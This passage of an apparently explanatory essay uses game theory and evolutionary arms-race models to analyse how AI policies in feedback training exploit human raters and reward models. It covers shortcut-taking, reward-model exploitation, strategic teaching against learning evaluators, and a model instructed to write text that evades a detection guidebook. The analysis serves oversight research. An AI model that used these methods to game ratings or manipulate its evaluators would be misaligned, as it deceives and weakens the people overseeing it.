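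Zrnic and colleagues point out that following is never worse than leading in a zero-sum game. In the two-check game, the size of the leader's disadvantage depends on whether the leader randomises. In each row below, one side commits to a strategy and the other plays a best response.

| Commitment | Evaluator's average loss |
|---|---|
| Evaluator always checks the reasoning | 1 |
| Evaluator checks the reasoning at random, 75% of the time | 0.75 |
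| Policy cuts the reasoning at random, 25% of the time | 0.75 |
| Policy always makes the same cut | 0 |

A slow evaluator who always checks the reasoning loses 1 point per answer, because the policy learns to cut the citations. One who always checks the citations loses 3 points. A slow evaluator who randomly checks the reasoning three times in four, and the citations otherwise, loses only 0.75, because the policy can learn these proportions but can't predict which check an answer will get. A fast evaluator facing a policy that always makes the same cut would catch every flaw and lose nothing.

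The two middle rows match because of John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which shows that the order of play doesn't matter in a finite zero-sum game when players can randomize. Being slower therefore doesn't hurt the human evaluator here, as long as they have chosen the right rate of checking and the individual checks stay unpredictable.

A leader who sets the wrong rate has a higher loss until the next revision. If the evaluator checks the reasoning only 70% of the time, the policy cuts it and the loss rises to 0.9. Checking too often does less harm, since the loss doesn't reach 0.9 until the rate is 90%.

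### An inspection game in which leading helps

The two-check game leaves out honest work. Now suppose the policy can either do a task properly or take a shortcut, and the evaluator can either audit the answer or accept it. The policy gets 0 for honest work, gains 1 from an uncaught shortcut and loses 4 if an audit catches it. The evaluator loses 1 point whenever it audits and 10 when it accepts a shortcut. An audit always catches a shortcut in time to prevent the 10-point loss.

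| | Evaluator audits | Evaluator does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy takes a shortcut** | Policy −4, evaluator −1 | Policy +1, evaluator −10 |
| **Policy works honestly** | Policy 0, evaluator −1 | Policy 0, evaluator 0 |

If the two sides choose at the same time, neither can settle on a single action. With an audit rate of $a$, a shortcut earns the policy $1 - 5a$ points on average, which is zero at $a = 20\%$. With a shortcut rate of $z$, the evaluator loses $10z$ points on average by skipping an audit and 1 point by doing one, so the two losses are equal at $z = 10\%$. At equilibrium, the evaluator therefore audits 20% of all answers, 10% of all answers contain shortcuts, and the evaluator loses 1 point on average.

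If the evaluator leads by committing to audit slightly more than 20% of answers, honest work becomes the policy's best response. The evaluator then misses no shortcuts and loses only about 0.2 points per answer to auditing, while the policy still gets 0. Auditing every answer would also keep the policy honest, but the evaluator would lose 1 point per answer, so the benefit again depends on randomising.

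The gain is an instance of a general result. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved that in finite two-player games where one player can commit to a mixed strategy, the leader's equilibrium payoffs are, as a set, at least as high as that player's Nash equilibrium payoffs in simultaneous play. The same holds for correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal can coordinate the players. Roughly, a leader can always commit to what it would have played anyway, and may find something better. The result compares leading with moving simultaneously, not with following, so it does not conflict with the regression examples.

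Inspection games have a long history in arms control and tax auditing. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) described how an inspector becomes the leader by announcing a strategy and committing to it. *Inspector Leadership* (2009), a chapter in a book whose earlier chapters treat inspection as zero-sum, questions that assumption because the inspected side can also behave legally and both sides want to avoid false alarms. False alarms also occur in feedback training when a rater penalises a sound answer, which lowers the policy's score and teaches it the wrong lesson.

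A larger penalty reduces how much the evaluator needs to audit. If the policy loses $F$ points for a caught shortcut, the critical audit rate is $1/(1+F)$, so raising $F$ from 4 to 9 halves the rate from 20% to 10%. The critical rate rises if audits miss some shortcuts. With a penalty of 4 points, the evaluator has to audit over 40% of answers if an audit catches only half of the shortcuts. If it catches less than a fifth of them, no audit rate will deter the policy at that penalty.

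### Slowness is not the same as commitment

A slow evaluator gets the leader's benefit only if it accounts for how the policy will respond. Suppose the evaluator slowly changes the audit rate in whichever direction would reduce its current losses, while the policy switches at once to whichever behavior scores highest. When the rate is above 20%, the policy works honestly, so each audit seems to waste 1 point and the evaluator audits less. When the rate drops below 20%, the policy always takes shortcuts. Each audit then saves a net 9 points, so the rate rises nine times as fast as it fell.

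The audit rate hovers around 20%, and the policy takes shortcuts a tenth of the time. The evaluator loses 0.2 points to audits and $0.8 \times 10 \times 0.1 = 0.8$ to missed shortcuts, for a total of 1 point, the same as in simultaneous play. To lose only 0.2, the evaluator must keep auditing just over a fifth of the answers even though the audits find nothing. The slow decision-maker in Zrnic and colleagues' model does this because it judges each choice by the loss after people have adapted.

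The policy could also hold the leader's position. The inspection literature had dismissed this possibility on the grounds that an offender cannot credibly commit to breaking the rules. *Commitment versus Flexibility* argues that an offender can lead when the enforcer observes an offence that the offender cannot take back. A released model fits this description fairly well, since its weights stay fixed while people decide how closely to check it. If it takes shortcuts in 9% of its answers, an evaluator who accepts everything loses 0.9 points per answer, which is less than it would lose by auditing, so it has no reason to check and the policy can keep taking shortcuts at that rate.

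### How long an exploit stays open

The players in these games know every possible move from the start. In real training, however, the policy has to find an exploit before it can use it, and the evaluator has to notice the exploit before closing it. Suppose the policy needs time $s$ to find a new exploit, the evaluator needs time $t$ to close it, and the policy then starts again. One full turn takes $s + t$, so the share of time with an open exploit is

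$$\frac{t}{s+t}.$$

If the policy takes 2 days to find a new exploit and the evaluator takes 14 days to close it, an exploit is open 14/(2 + 14) = 87.5% of the time. When these times vary between exploits, the same formula holds for their averages.

The share of time that exploits are open depends only on the ratio of the evaluator's response time to the policy's discovery time. Cutting the response time from 14 days to 7 lowers that share to about 78%, as does keeping it at 14 days and doubling the discovery time from 2 days to 4. If the policy still needs 2 days for each discovery, the evaluator would have to close each exploit in under seven hours to reverse the original figures and keep exploits open only 12.5% of the time.

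The formula is too optimistic about the evaluator if the policy keeps finding new exploits while old ones are still open. If the policy finds a new exploit every 2 days and each stays open for 14, an average of seven are open at once. The formula is too pessimistic if exploits run out. If there are only ten to find, one after another, the evaluator faces 140 days of open exploits in total. A faster policy makes those days come sooner but doesn't add to them, so the total still depends on how quickly the evaluator closes each exploit.

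Speed has a lasting effect in the turn-taking model because the evaluator's best moments, when no exploit is open, bring no gain to offset its earlier losses. In the smooth two-check game, by contrast, the evaluator loses less than 0.75 for half of each lap, which cancels out the half in which it loses more.

The cancellation in the two-check game is exact. As before, let $x$ be the distance of the evaluator's checking rate from 75% and $a$ the evaluator's adaptation rate. The learning equation for the evaluator then gives a total loss over time $T$ of

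$$0.75\,T + \frac{x_0^2 - x_T^2}{2a},$$

where $x_0$ and $x_T$ are the distances at the start and the end. The policy's adaptation rate does not appear. Whenever the evaluator's checking rate returns to its starting value, the average loss since then is exactly 0.75, whatever the policy did in between. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *No Coin Left Behind*, prove the general version for zero-sum games in continuous time. Against a learner who uses "follow the regularised leader", the opponent's total reward over a given period depends only on its average strategy.

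### Looking ahead

The cancellation is less exact when the evaluator learns in steps, and an opponent who knows the learning rule can exploit this. Suppose the evaluator updates after every batch with step size $h$. A policy that repeatedly cuts the reasoning in one batch and the citations in the next three earns $1.5h$ points per batch more than the equilibrium value. If the evaluator starts by checking only citations, the policy can also gain about $0.28/h$ points in total before the evaluator catches up.

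Large steps therefore make the evaluator easy to manipulate, while small steps make its early mistakes last longer. Over 1,000 batches, such a policy would take about 280 extra points from an evaluator with step size 0.001, about 40 at 0.014 and about 150 at 0.1. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis find the same trade-off for a broad family of learning rules, with the best step size shrinking in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

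In zero-sum games, these gains become negligible per round if the learner's regret vanishes. When interests partly overlap, an opponent who plans ahead may get a permanent advantage. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, call the planning player the optimiser and the other the learner. They show that if none of the learner's actions is redundant, the optimiser can get very close to its Stackelberg value, the payoff it would have as leader, against any learner whose average regret vanishes. The optimiser only has to keep playing the right mixed strategy while the other side learns, and does not need to be the slower side.

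Sometimes the optimiser can get even more. Deng and colleagues consider *mean-based* learners, which rarely choose an action whose total past payoff is well below another's. Multiplicative weights is one such learner. In their example, each cell lists the optimiser's payoff and then the learner's, and $\varepsilon$ is a very small positive number.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, $\varepsilon$ | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
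| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser's Stackelberg value is 0. But suppose it plays Top for the first half of the game. The learner settles on Left, which is slightly better than Right, while Middle builds up a large deficit. The optimiser then switches to Bottom. Left soon falls behind, and the learner turns to Right, whose total is still 0. Middle would now be the learner's best choice, but its losses from the first half keep its total behind until the end. The optimiser earns 2 points per round for nearly all of the second half, so it averages about 1 per round over the whole game.

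Game theorists call this *strategic teaching*. A player acts to steer what a learning opponent learns, usually accepting a worse result now for a better one later. A human evaluator who judged each kind of check by its whole record would be vulnerable to this, because a check that had found nothing for a year would still look like a waste of time long after the policy had started producing the flaw it catches.

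Deng and colleagues also show that the optimiser cannot get a lasting gain over its Stackelberg value if the game is zero-sum or the learner has only two actions. The policy therefore cannot get such a gain in the two-check game or the inspection game. A learner with more actions can protect itself by keeping its *swap regret* low. For each action, it checks whether some other action would have done better in the rounds when it played that one. In the example, the learner would find that Middle beat Right in the rounds when it chose Right. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes a standard way to convert any rule with vanishing ordinary regret into one with vanishing swap regret. For an evaluator, this would mean keeping a separate record of what each check missed, which is possible only if someone later finds the missed flaws.

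A learner can also defend itself by reacting less. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) considers a leader who learns from the responses of far-sighted agents. These agents hold back information that the leader could later use against them, so the paper proposes "minimally reactive" learning rules. If an agent's behaviour today has little effect on how the leader will treat it tomorrow, the agent has less reason to give up anything today to hide information, and the leader may therefore be better off learning more slowly.

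An evaluator made up of many raters may be harder to steer. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game in which an optimiser facing two learners gets less than its Stackelberg value. The optimiser is still guaranteed a modified version of that value, in which the learners' responses may be correlated. This matters only if raters learn separately, since raters who all follow the same revised guidelines are closer to a single learner.

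A player can also combine speed with commitment. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* reports that online retailers with faster pricing technology respond quickly to slower rivals' price changes. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) models a firm that has a fast-reacting algorithm and is partly committed to its reaction rule. The firm can push prices well above the usual equilibrium, even though its rival only maximises short-run profit. In simulations, this happened rapidly when the rival used a simple learning process. An AI policy in a similar position would respond to each change in the ratings in a way that taught raters not to make that change.

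However, planning well can be hard even for an optimiser that knows all the payoffs and the learner's exact rule. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) show in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that in general-sum games, no efficient algorithm can always find a plan within a small fixed loss per round of the best one, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This holds for a wide class of mean-based learners, but it is a worst-case result, and a simple plan like the one in Deng and colleagues' example may still work in a particular game. In zero-sum games, an optimiser that responds quickly has little to gain from planning ahead, because playing a best response to the learner's current strategy in each round comes within the learner's regret of the best possible total.

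In the inspection game, by contrast, planning ahead matters a great deal. If the evaluator plans and the policy only learns, the evaluator can keep the audit rate just above 20% and lose about 0.2 points per answer. If the policy plans and the evaluator only learns, the policy can keep its shortcut rate just below 10%, and the evaluator loses close to 1 point per answer. Deng and colleagues' theorem applies in both cases, regardless of which side updates more often.

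People sometimes use this kind of foresight against much faster machines. Zrnic and colleagues cite a study of ride-hailing drivers who logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then logged back on. The algorithm reacted faster than the drivers could, but they profited because they knew how it would react. The people running feedback training can plan the same way when they set audit rates and guidelines. A policy trained only on its immediate score has no incentive to accept a lower rating now to change how people will rate it later.

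## What do arms races between signalling and receiving animals show?

Many animals depend on how others respond to their signals. A chick begs and its parent brings more or less food, or a male displays and a female mates with him or doesn't. When their interests differ, natural selection changes both the signals and the responses, although neither animal has to plan this. AI policies and human evaluators that adapt to each other have a similar relationship.

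Dawkins and Krebs, in *Arms races between and within species* (1979), explained how such a relationship can escalate. An adaptation on one side changes the selection pressure on the other, which may then evolve a counter-adaptation. They argued that signallers evolve ways to manipulate receivers into acting against their own interests, while receivers evolve what Hurd (2010), in *Honest Signaling*, calls sales resistance. An arms race can end with one side extinct, or with one side at its optimum and the other unable to reach its own. Both sides may also reach a local optimum, as flowers and bees seem to have done, or the race may cycle forever.

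### Which side is under more pressure?

Under the *life-dinner principle*, Dawkins and Krebs expected the side with more at stake to be ahead. A rabbit that loses a race with a fox dies, while a fox that loses only misses a meal, so selection should act more strongly on the rabbits. In feedback training, the policy is in the rabbit's position, because ratings determine which of its behaviours survive. A rater who earns a fixed sum per answer has less at stake, since missing a flaw doesn't reduce their pay.

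The principle is less reliable than it sounds. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, measured selection as the proportional gain in lifespan from a small change in $p$, the chance that an attack succeeds. In their model, each of $N_y$ predators makes $a$ attacks per unit of time on a population of $N_x$ prey. Predators and prey die of other causes at rates $\mu_y$ and $\mu_x$. Predators also starve at rate $b/(ap)$, so a higher $b$ means that they need each meal more. Selection is stronger on the prey only if

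$$b < (ap)^2\,\frac{N_y}{N_x}\,\frac{\mu_y}{\mu_x}.$$

With one attack per unit of time, a success rate of one half and equal death rates from other causes, $b$ has to be below 0.25 if predators and prey are equally numerous. If there are ten prey for every predator, it has to be below 0.025, because each prey animal faces a tenth as many attacks and gains less from being good at escaping. This is the *rare-enemy principle*, and since prey usually outnumber their predators, it can easily override the life-dinner principle.

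Raters also have little opportunity to learn about an exploit while it is rare. If it occurs in one answer in 200, a rater who reads 50 answers a day will see it about once every four days. The pressure on raters grows only as the exploit spreads.

### Loud displays and whispers

In 1984, Krebs and Dawkins predicted that animal signals would depend on how much the interests of signaller and receiver conflict. Receivers with conflicting interests would become sceptical, so signallers would have to put more and more effort into displays to persuade them. If their interests coincided, receivers would be eager to respond, and signals would shrink to "conspiratorial whispers" that take little effort.

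*Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication* (Noble, 1999) tested this prediction with simulated evolution. In the game, the signaller knows whether a hidden state is high or low, for instance whether it has found food. It can send a signal, which lowers its score, and the receiver can respond, which lowers the receiver's score by 1. If the receiver responds when the state is high, each also gets a payoff, which may be negative. Noble ran 25 simulations of 500 generations for each of 121 combinations of these payoffs.

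Stable communication evolved only when both signaller and receiver gained from it. When their interests conflicted, the expected race towards costlier signals never started, because receivers had no reason to keep responding. But when Noble let signals take any cost, they were costliest where the receiver barely gained from responding, and became less costly as the receiver's gain rose. Both loud displays and whispers therefore appeared, but only where both sides gained.

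Manipulation did evolve when receivers' responses mutated ten times more slowly than signals. Signallers with a lot to gain could then get responses that harmed the receivers, and these signals were the most costly. Noble found this result puzzling. The receivers may not have simply fallen behind, because on average they demanded about as strong a signal as when both sides mutated at the same rate.

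Noble's signallers neither gain nor lose from a receiver's response when the state is low, whereas a policy benefits from a high rating whether or not the answer is good. When Noble made signallers benefit from every response, communication almost completely broke down, and receivers either always responded or never did. Communication largely recovered when signalling reduced the signaller's payoff five times as much in the low state as in the high state. This is a version of Amotz Zahavi's *handicap principle*, which holds that a signal can stay honest if faking it would lose the signaller more than it gains. A program that has to pass a demanding set of tests is a signal of this kind, since a wrong program is harder to get through them. A confident tone is not, since it is as easy to produce for a wrong answer as for a right one.

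Hurd argues against treating a signal's loudness as a measure of conflict, since poisonous animals often have conspicuous warning colours even though they and their predators both benefit if the predator stays away. Hurd also describes signals that are honest only on average. If 5% of $20 bills were counterfeit and nobody could tell which ones, people might accept every bill at a value of $19. Similarly, a rater who gives some credit for a confident tone could be right on average while overrating particular answers. The rater would no longer be right on average if training made confident wrong answers more common and the rater kept giving the same credit.

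### When the slower side gets the better deal

When two populations are in pure conflict, biologists usually expect the faster-evolving one to do better. They call this the *Red Queen effect*, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) showed in *The Red King effect* that the slower population can do better when both gain from cooperating but each benefits more from different terms.

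In *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017) compared these situations using two games. Each cell gives population 1's payoff first.

| Antagonistic game | Population 2 plays C | Population 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Population 1 plays A** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Population 1 plays B** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

| Mutualistic game | Population 2 gives way (C) | Population 2 insists (D) |
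|---|---|---|
| **Population 1 insists (A)** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Population 1 gives way (B)** | $k$, $k$ | 1, 2 |

The antagonistic game is like the two-check game with equal stakes. In the mutualistic game, $k$ lies between 0 and 2. Play can settle once exactly one population gives way, but each population does better if the other gives way.

Bergstrom and Lachmann studied the mutualistic game in infinitely large populations without mutation, where a strategy spreads in proportion to its advantage over the population's average. One population ends up giving way, and the starting point determines which. The slower population gets its preferred outcome from more than half of the possible starting points if $k$ is above 1, and from fewer than half if $k$ is below 1.

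This is easier to see when the difference in speed is extreme. If population 2 adapts fully before population 1 has moved, population 2 gives way whenever more than $(2-k)/(3-k)$ of population 1 insists. At $k = 3/2$, this threshold is one third, so population 1 gets its way from two thirds of the starting points. At $k = 1/2$, the threshold is 60%, so population 1 gets its way from only 40%. The slow population is in effect a Stackelberg leader, committed to whatever it was doing at the start. In a book chapter on the same effect, Bergstrom and Lachmann compare slow evolution to tying one's hands in a negotiation. Frean and Abraham (2004), in *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations*, found something similar in a model of cooperation between two species, where the fast-adapting species became highly cooperative while the slow one gave little in return.

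Veller and colleagues qualified this result by using finite populations, where a harmful mutation sometimes spreads by luck. They also separated four factors that make a population evolve faster. One is the strength of selection, which is how much a difference in payoff affects reproduction. The table shows how a population fares if it is faster in only one of these respects.

| Population 1 has | Antagonistic, short run | Antagonistic, long run | Mutualistic, small $k$, short run | Mutualistic, small $k$, long run | Mutualistic, large $k$, short run | Mutualistic, large $k$, long run |
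|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter generations | Better | Better | Better | No effect | Worse | No effect |
| More mutations | No effect | Better | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Stronger selection | Better | Better | Better | Worse | Worse | Better |
| More members | Better | Better | Better | Worse | Worse | Better |

The short-run results come from calculations over 50 generations with particular parameter values. The long-run results are exact when mutations are very rare. The boundary between small and large $k$ is $1/(1+w)$, where $w$ is the strength of selection.

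In the antagonistic game, all four kinds of speed help in the long run. A higher mutation rate makes no difference over 50 generations, because in that time selection mostly acts on variants that already exist. Over longer periods, new variants matter a great deal. If population 1 gets $r$ times as many new mutations and the populations are otherwise alike, the ratio of its winning time to its losing time is

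$$\frac{1+\beta r}{\beta + r}, \qquad \beta = (1+w)^{N-1},$$

where $N$ is the size of each population. When selection is strong, $\beta$ is large and the ratio approaches $r$. A population with ten times the supply of mutations is then ahead 10/11 of the time, just as in the turn-taking formula for exploits.

In the mutualistic game, the short-run results match Bergstrom and Lachmann's, but the long-run results can be the opposite. Over thousands of generations, the populations occasionally switch from one arrangement to the other. When $k$ is small, a switch usually starts when the population that has been giving way begins to insist, even though both then get nothing. Selection acts against this change, so it happens more easily in a population under weak selection. The other population then gives way, and strong selection keeps it doing so.

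Small differences in selection strength can have large effects. With 100 members in each population and $k = 0.8$, raising one population's selection strength from 0.15 to 0.16 lowered by 30% the ratio of time spent in its preferred arrangement to time spent in the other. Varying generation times and mutation rates over ten orders of magnitude had less effect. But when populations are large and selection is strong, switches between arrangements are so rare that only the short-run results matter in practice.

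The advantage of evolving slowly also depends on other details of the game. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, found that adding rewards, or giving the two species unequal payoffs or numbers of partners, could shift the advantage between the faster and slower species. *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (2013) found that faster evolution may be favourable again when more than two players interact at once.

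Low stakes, then, are a disadvantage under pure conflict but may help when the two sides only disagree about how to cooperate. *The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (2025) reports such an effect in a model of researchers choosing rules for author order. Senior researchers who contribute more also lose more when a collaboration fails, so they adapt faster and can end up accepting a rule that favours junior colleagues. Raters could benefit in the same way if a policy could learn several good styles of answer and the raters held out for the one they liked best. This wouldn't protect them from exploits, for which pure conflict is the better comparison.

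### The Game of Presence

In these games, each side has a short list of moves or, at most, a range of signal strengths, but real displays can vary in many more ways. Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002), in *Spectacular phenomena and limits to rationality in genetic and cultural evolution*, studied what happens when signallers can change their appearance.

In the Game of Presence, a receiver chooses how much effort $x$ to spend in response to a signaller. For example, a female bird might put more effort into breeding if a male is present in the territory. If the signaller is there, it gains $x$ and the receiver gains $x - x^2$. The receiver does best with an effort of 0.5, which gives it 0.25 and the signaller 0.5. If the receiver made more effort than this, the signaller would gain more and the receiver less. At an effort of 0.9, the signaller gains 0.9 and the receiver only 0.09.

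If the receiver always knows whether the signaller is present, effort stays at 0.5. Enquist and colleagues made the game more realistic by having receivers respond to what they see. They simulated 100 signallers and 100 receivers over 15,000 generations. Each signaller had one of a fixed number of appearances, and each receiver had a separate response, between 0 and 1, to every possible appearance. In each generation, every signaller met every receiver, and individuals with higher payoffs were more likely to reproduce. One percent of the new individuals were mutants. A mutant signaller got a random appearance, and a mutant receiver got a random new response to one appearance.

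Every run started at the equilibrium, with identical signallers and receivers that responded to all appearances with an effort of 0.5. This equilibrium remained stable only when there was a single possible appearance. With two or more, new signals kept replacing old ones, and in most runs signallers got an effort of more than 0.5 from receivers. Effort rose with the number of possible appearances. The most common signal changed roughly once every 70 to 250 generations (a rate of 0.004 to 0.014 per generation).

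Receivers remain vulnerable because selection preserves their resistance only to signals in current use. If no signaller has a particular appearance, a receiver that would respond to it with 0.9 loses no fitness, so responses to unused appearances can drift.

With ten possible appearances, a mutation changes any given response in one new receiver in 1,000. Changes that selection does not affect take over a population at the same rate as they arise in an individual, so by a rough estimate each unused response should change once every 1,000 generations, to a random value between 0 and 1. If nine unused responses have all drifted independently, the highest will be 0.9 on average. A signaller that adopts the matching appearance gains almost twice as much as at equilibrium, so its descendants spread. Selection then brings the response back towards 0.5. Meanwhile, resistance to the abandoned signals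 starts to decay, so an old signal may eventually work again.

Enquist and colleagues also ran simulations in which half of the appearances cost the signaller 0.1. The cost reduced the manipulation somewhat, but signallers still used the costly appearances quite often.

No real animal could store a separate response to every appearance, because even an eye with 1,000 receptors, each on or off, could receive $2^{1000}$ patterns. Animals generalise from what they know, and sometimes respond more strongly to something new than to the familiar version. Oystercatchers, for instance, may prefer to sit on an egg larger than their own. When Enquist and colleagues gave the receivers a small neural network that could generalise, manipulation declined but did not disappear. Giving the network more receptors made it more vulnerable on average. A more complex receiver can distinguish more things, but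 it also gives signallers more ways to influence it.

After both sides had evolved for 150,000 generations, Enquist and colleagues stopped one side from evolving. Signallers that evolved alone for another 150,000 generations became better at manipulation, while receivers that evolved alone reached the optimal effort. In a similar experiment with living fruit flies in 1996, William Rice let males evolve for 30 to 40 generations while preventing the females from evolving in response. The males became better at mating with females that had already mated, and females exposed to them died at a higher rate than females exposed to control males. A policy that trains against raters who never change is in the same position as these males, because the other side does not adapt to it.

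### How far the analogy holds for raters

Enquist and colleagues say that for manipulation to evolve, the two sides' interests must conflict at least partly, receivers must respond to what signallers do, and signallers must have many possible strategies, with new ones arising from time to time. Human rating of AI answers meets all three conditions. Answers can vary in length, tone, layout, use of examples and much else. Twenty independent yes-or-no features allow about a million kinds of answer, and raters will have learned from experience to judge very few of them.

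The decay of resistance carries over less directly to human raters. People forget, and new raters may never have seen an exploit that their predecessors learned to spot. But a written guideline doesn't mutate, so resistance can last even when the exploit is absent, provided the company keeps the guideline and raters follow it. A policy with a million kinds of answer to choose from can still keep finding new weaknesses, so the analogy is stronger for new exploits than for returning ones.

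People can also reason about exploits they haven't seen. A rater who discovers an invented citation can start checking all citations, including those in unfamiliar formats. In the simulation, a useful response spread only through reproduction, while a rater can warn colleagues the same day. Receivers in the Game of Presence could change only their effort, but a company can change the rules by requiring answers in a fixed format, which reduces the number of possible appearances, or by keeping a record of old exploits.

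Enquist and colleagues argue that human behaviour is more open to manipulation than that of other species because cultural inventions appear much faster than genetic changes. This is a good argument about inherited defences, which cannot have evolved against recent advertising. But it applies less to learned defences, and they themselves predict that an advertisement loses its effect as consumers adapt to it.

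A policy also differs from a population of signallers because training pushes it directly towards higher scores, whereas mutations are random. But a signaller benefits from a receiver's weakness as soon as they meet, while a policy benefits from a human evaluator's weakness only if the reward model shares it. If earlier ratings don't reflect the weakness, the policy may not exploit it until developers collect new ratings.

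Biologists can test directly whether resistance lasts. *The potential for arms race and Red Queen coevolution* describes time-shift experiments, in which researchers expose hosts to parasites from other points in time. In a steadily escalating arms race, hosts should resist all earlier parasites, but if the two sides cycle, older parasites may succeed again. A developer could run a similar experiment by mixing an old policy's answers into the current raters' work, then comparing how many of that policy's exploits these raters catch with how many the original raters caught.

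## How fast do people adapt compared with models, and in which direction?

Game theorists and biologists choose the learning speeds in their models, but the speeds of human evaluators and AI policies depend on people, computers and company routines, and researchers have measured only some of them. Speed can mean how much a learner changes per example or per day. People can change noticeably after a few examples, while a policy usually needs far more but can process them much faster.

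People may need little exposure to a chatbot to pick up its word choices. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 496 people played 12 rounds of a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that the researchers had secretly told to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When people then described the pictures themselves, they used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17% of the time. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, and with new pictures, the figures were still 58% and 23%. Only 15 people noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

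Reward models learn more slowly per example. Bai, Jones and colleagues trained reward models on about 140,000 human comparisons for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) and found that each doubling of the data added roughly the same amount of accuracy. The chatbot experiment shows that people change quickly, but not that they quickly become good judges, because copying a synonym is much easier than learning to judge answers.

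### Three clocks

Within a training run, the policy changes after every batch of its own answers. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested how long such a run stays reliable. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its answers with both. The two scores agreed for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit that model's errors. A person who read 50 answers a day would need over eight years to read 150,000.

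This test can't detect exploits that work on people. Both reward models learned from the same group of raters, so exploiting a weakness that the raters shared would raise both scores.

New human ratings arrive much more slowly. Bai and colleagues updated their reward models and policies with fresh ratings roughly once a week for about five weeks, using 22,000 comparisons in total, or about 4,400 a week. Meta's *Llama 2* report (2023) describes 14 weekly batches with over a million comparisons in total, or more than 70,000 a week. Meta got at least sixteen times as many comparisons per week partly by taking on more raters, which doesn't make any individual rater learn faster. For its next model, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta again collected new ratings in every cycle, and also gave raters feedback and made the prompts harder as the model improved.

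Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reports a much shorter cycle. It trains its coding model on signals from users and can produce a new version every five hours. According to Daily Dose of DS, an educational site that dates Cursor's account to March 2026, these signals include whether the user kept a suggested edit and whether they sent a dissatisfied follow-up message. A programmer could use two or three versions in one working day. The policy gets people's reactions sooner, but people don't learn any faster, and what they learned about one version may not be true of the next.

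The dates of changes to rating guidelines and staff are the hardest to establish. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose about their preference data, found a figure of about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, a general statement that the data was better and more plentiful for Llama 3, and a vague reference to model-based filters for Llama 4.

Bai and colleagues report that their group of raters changed during the project. Roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data, and the researchers decided which of them to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were. They thought the quality of the raters had probably improved. The differences between some models' ratings were also smaller than in an earlier experiment. The main reason was a change in how the models generated text, but the researchers thought the raters' expectations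 might have changed too, because most had recently been working with better models. That would be a direct case of raters adapting to a policy, though the experiment could not separate it from the other causes.

Reward models provide some indirect evidence. If people change how they rate, a reward model trained on their old ratings should predict the new ones badly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes repeated rounds of improvement to a commercial chat model, found that its reward models predicted later batches of ratings with about 55–60% accuracy on one kind of chat data and 50–55% on another. Guessing between two answers would give 50%. The paper suggests that each batch captures rather different preferences.

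But the raters may not have changed. In Meta's weekly batches for Llama 2, the share of near-ties rose sharply over time, because the improved models often gave two equally good answers. Near-ties are hard to predict even when standards stay the same. A developer could find out which explanation is right by asking its current raters to judge old pairs of answers again.

### Learning to see through a model

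Some people become very good at recognising AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, asked people to judge 300 non-fiction articles in five batches of 60. Half of each batch came from newspapers and magazines, and a language model wrote the other half from the same titles.

Four people who didn't use language models for writing judged the first batch. They recognised 57% of the AI articles but also mistook 52% of the human ones for AI, so they were close to guessing. Five people who often used language models for writing recognised 93% and made that mistake with only 3%. These five, whom the researchers call experts, then judged the remaining batches without being told which of their answers were right. Their majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles.

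The experts' vote made no mistakes in a batch where the model had paraphrased its articles to disguise them. For the last batch, the researchers paid the experts to list the clues they relied on and compiled the lists into a guidebook. They then told o1-Pro, an OpenAI model, to write articles that would get past a detector who followed the guidebook. The vote was again right about all 60 articles.

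Individual experts did worse than the vote of all five. One had come to treat slang and contractions as signs of a human author and recognised none of the 30 disguised articles. Another recognised 90% but also wrongly flagged 23% of the human articles. On average, a single expert missed 26% of the disguised articles. The vote did better because the five experts looked for different things, so a company that collects one rating per answer would not get the same protection.

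The researchers also gave the guidebook to GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, and used it as the detector. It caught only about 3% of the disguised articles, which is not very surprising because o1-Pro had written them to beat that guidebook. But four of the five people who had supplied the clues still recognised most of the articles, so they evidently noticed more than they had written down. Written guidelines may therefore be easier for a policy to evade than the experienced people who helped write them.

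Brief training helps much less. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 untrained people to judge whether each of five texts was written by a human or by a machine (GPT-2 or GPT-3, early OpenAI models). People who saw GPT-3's texts were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. Another 1,170 people first received more detailed instructions, three practice texts with answers, or three pairs of texts to compare.

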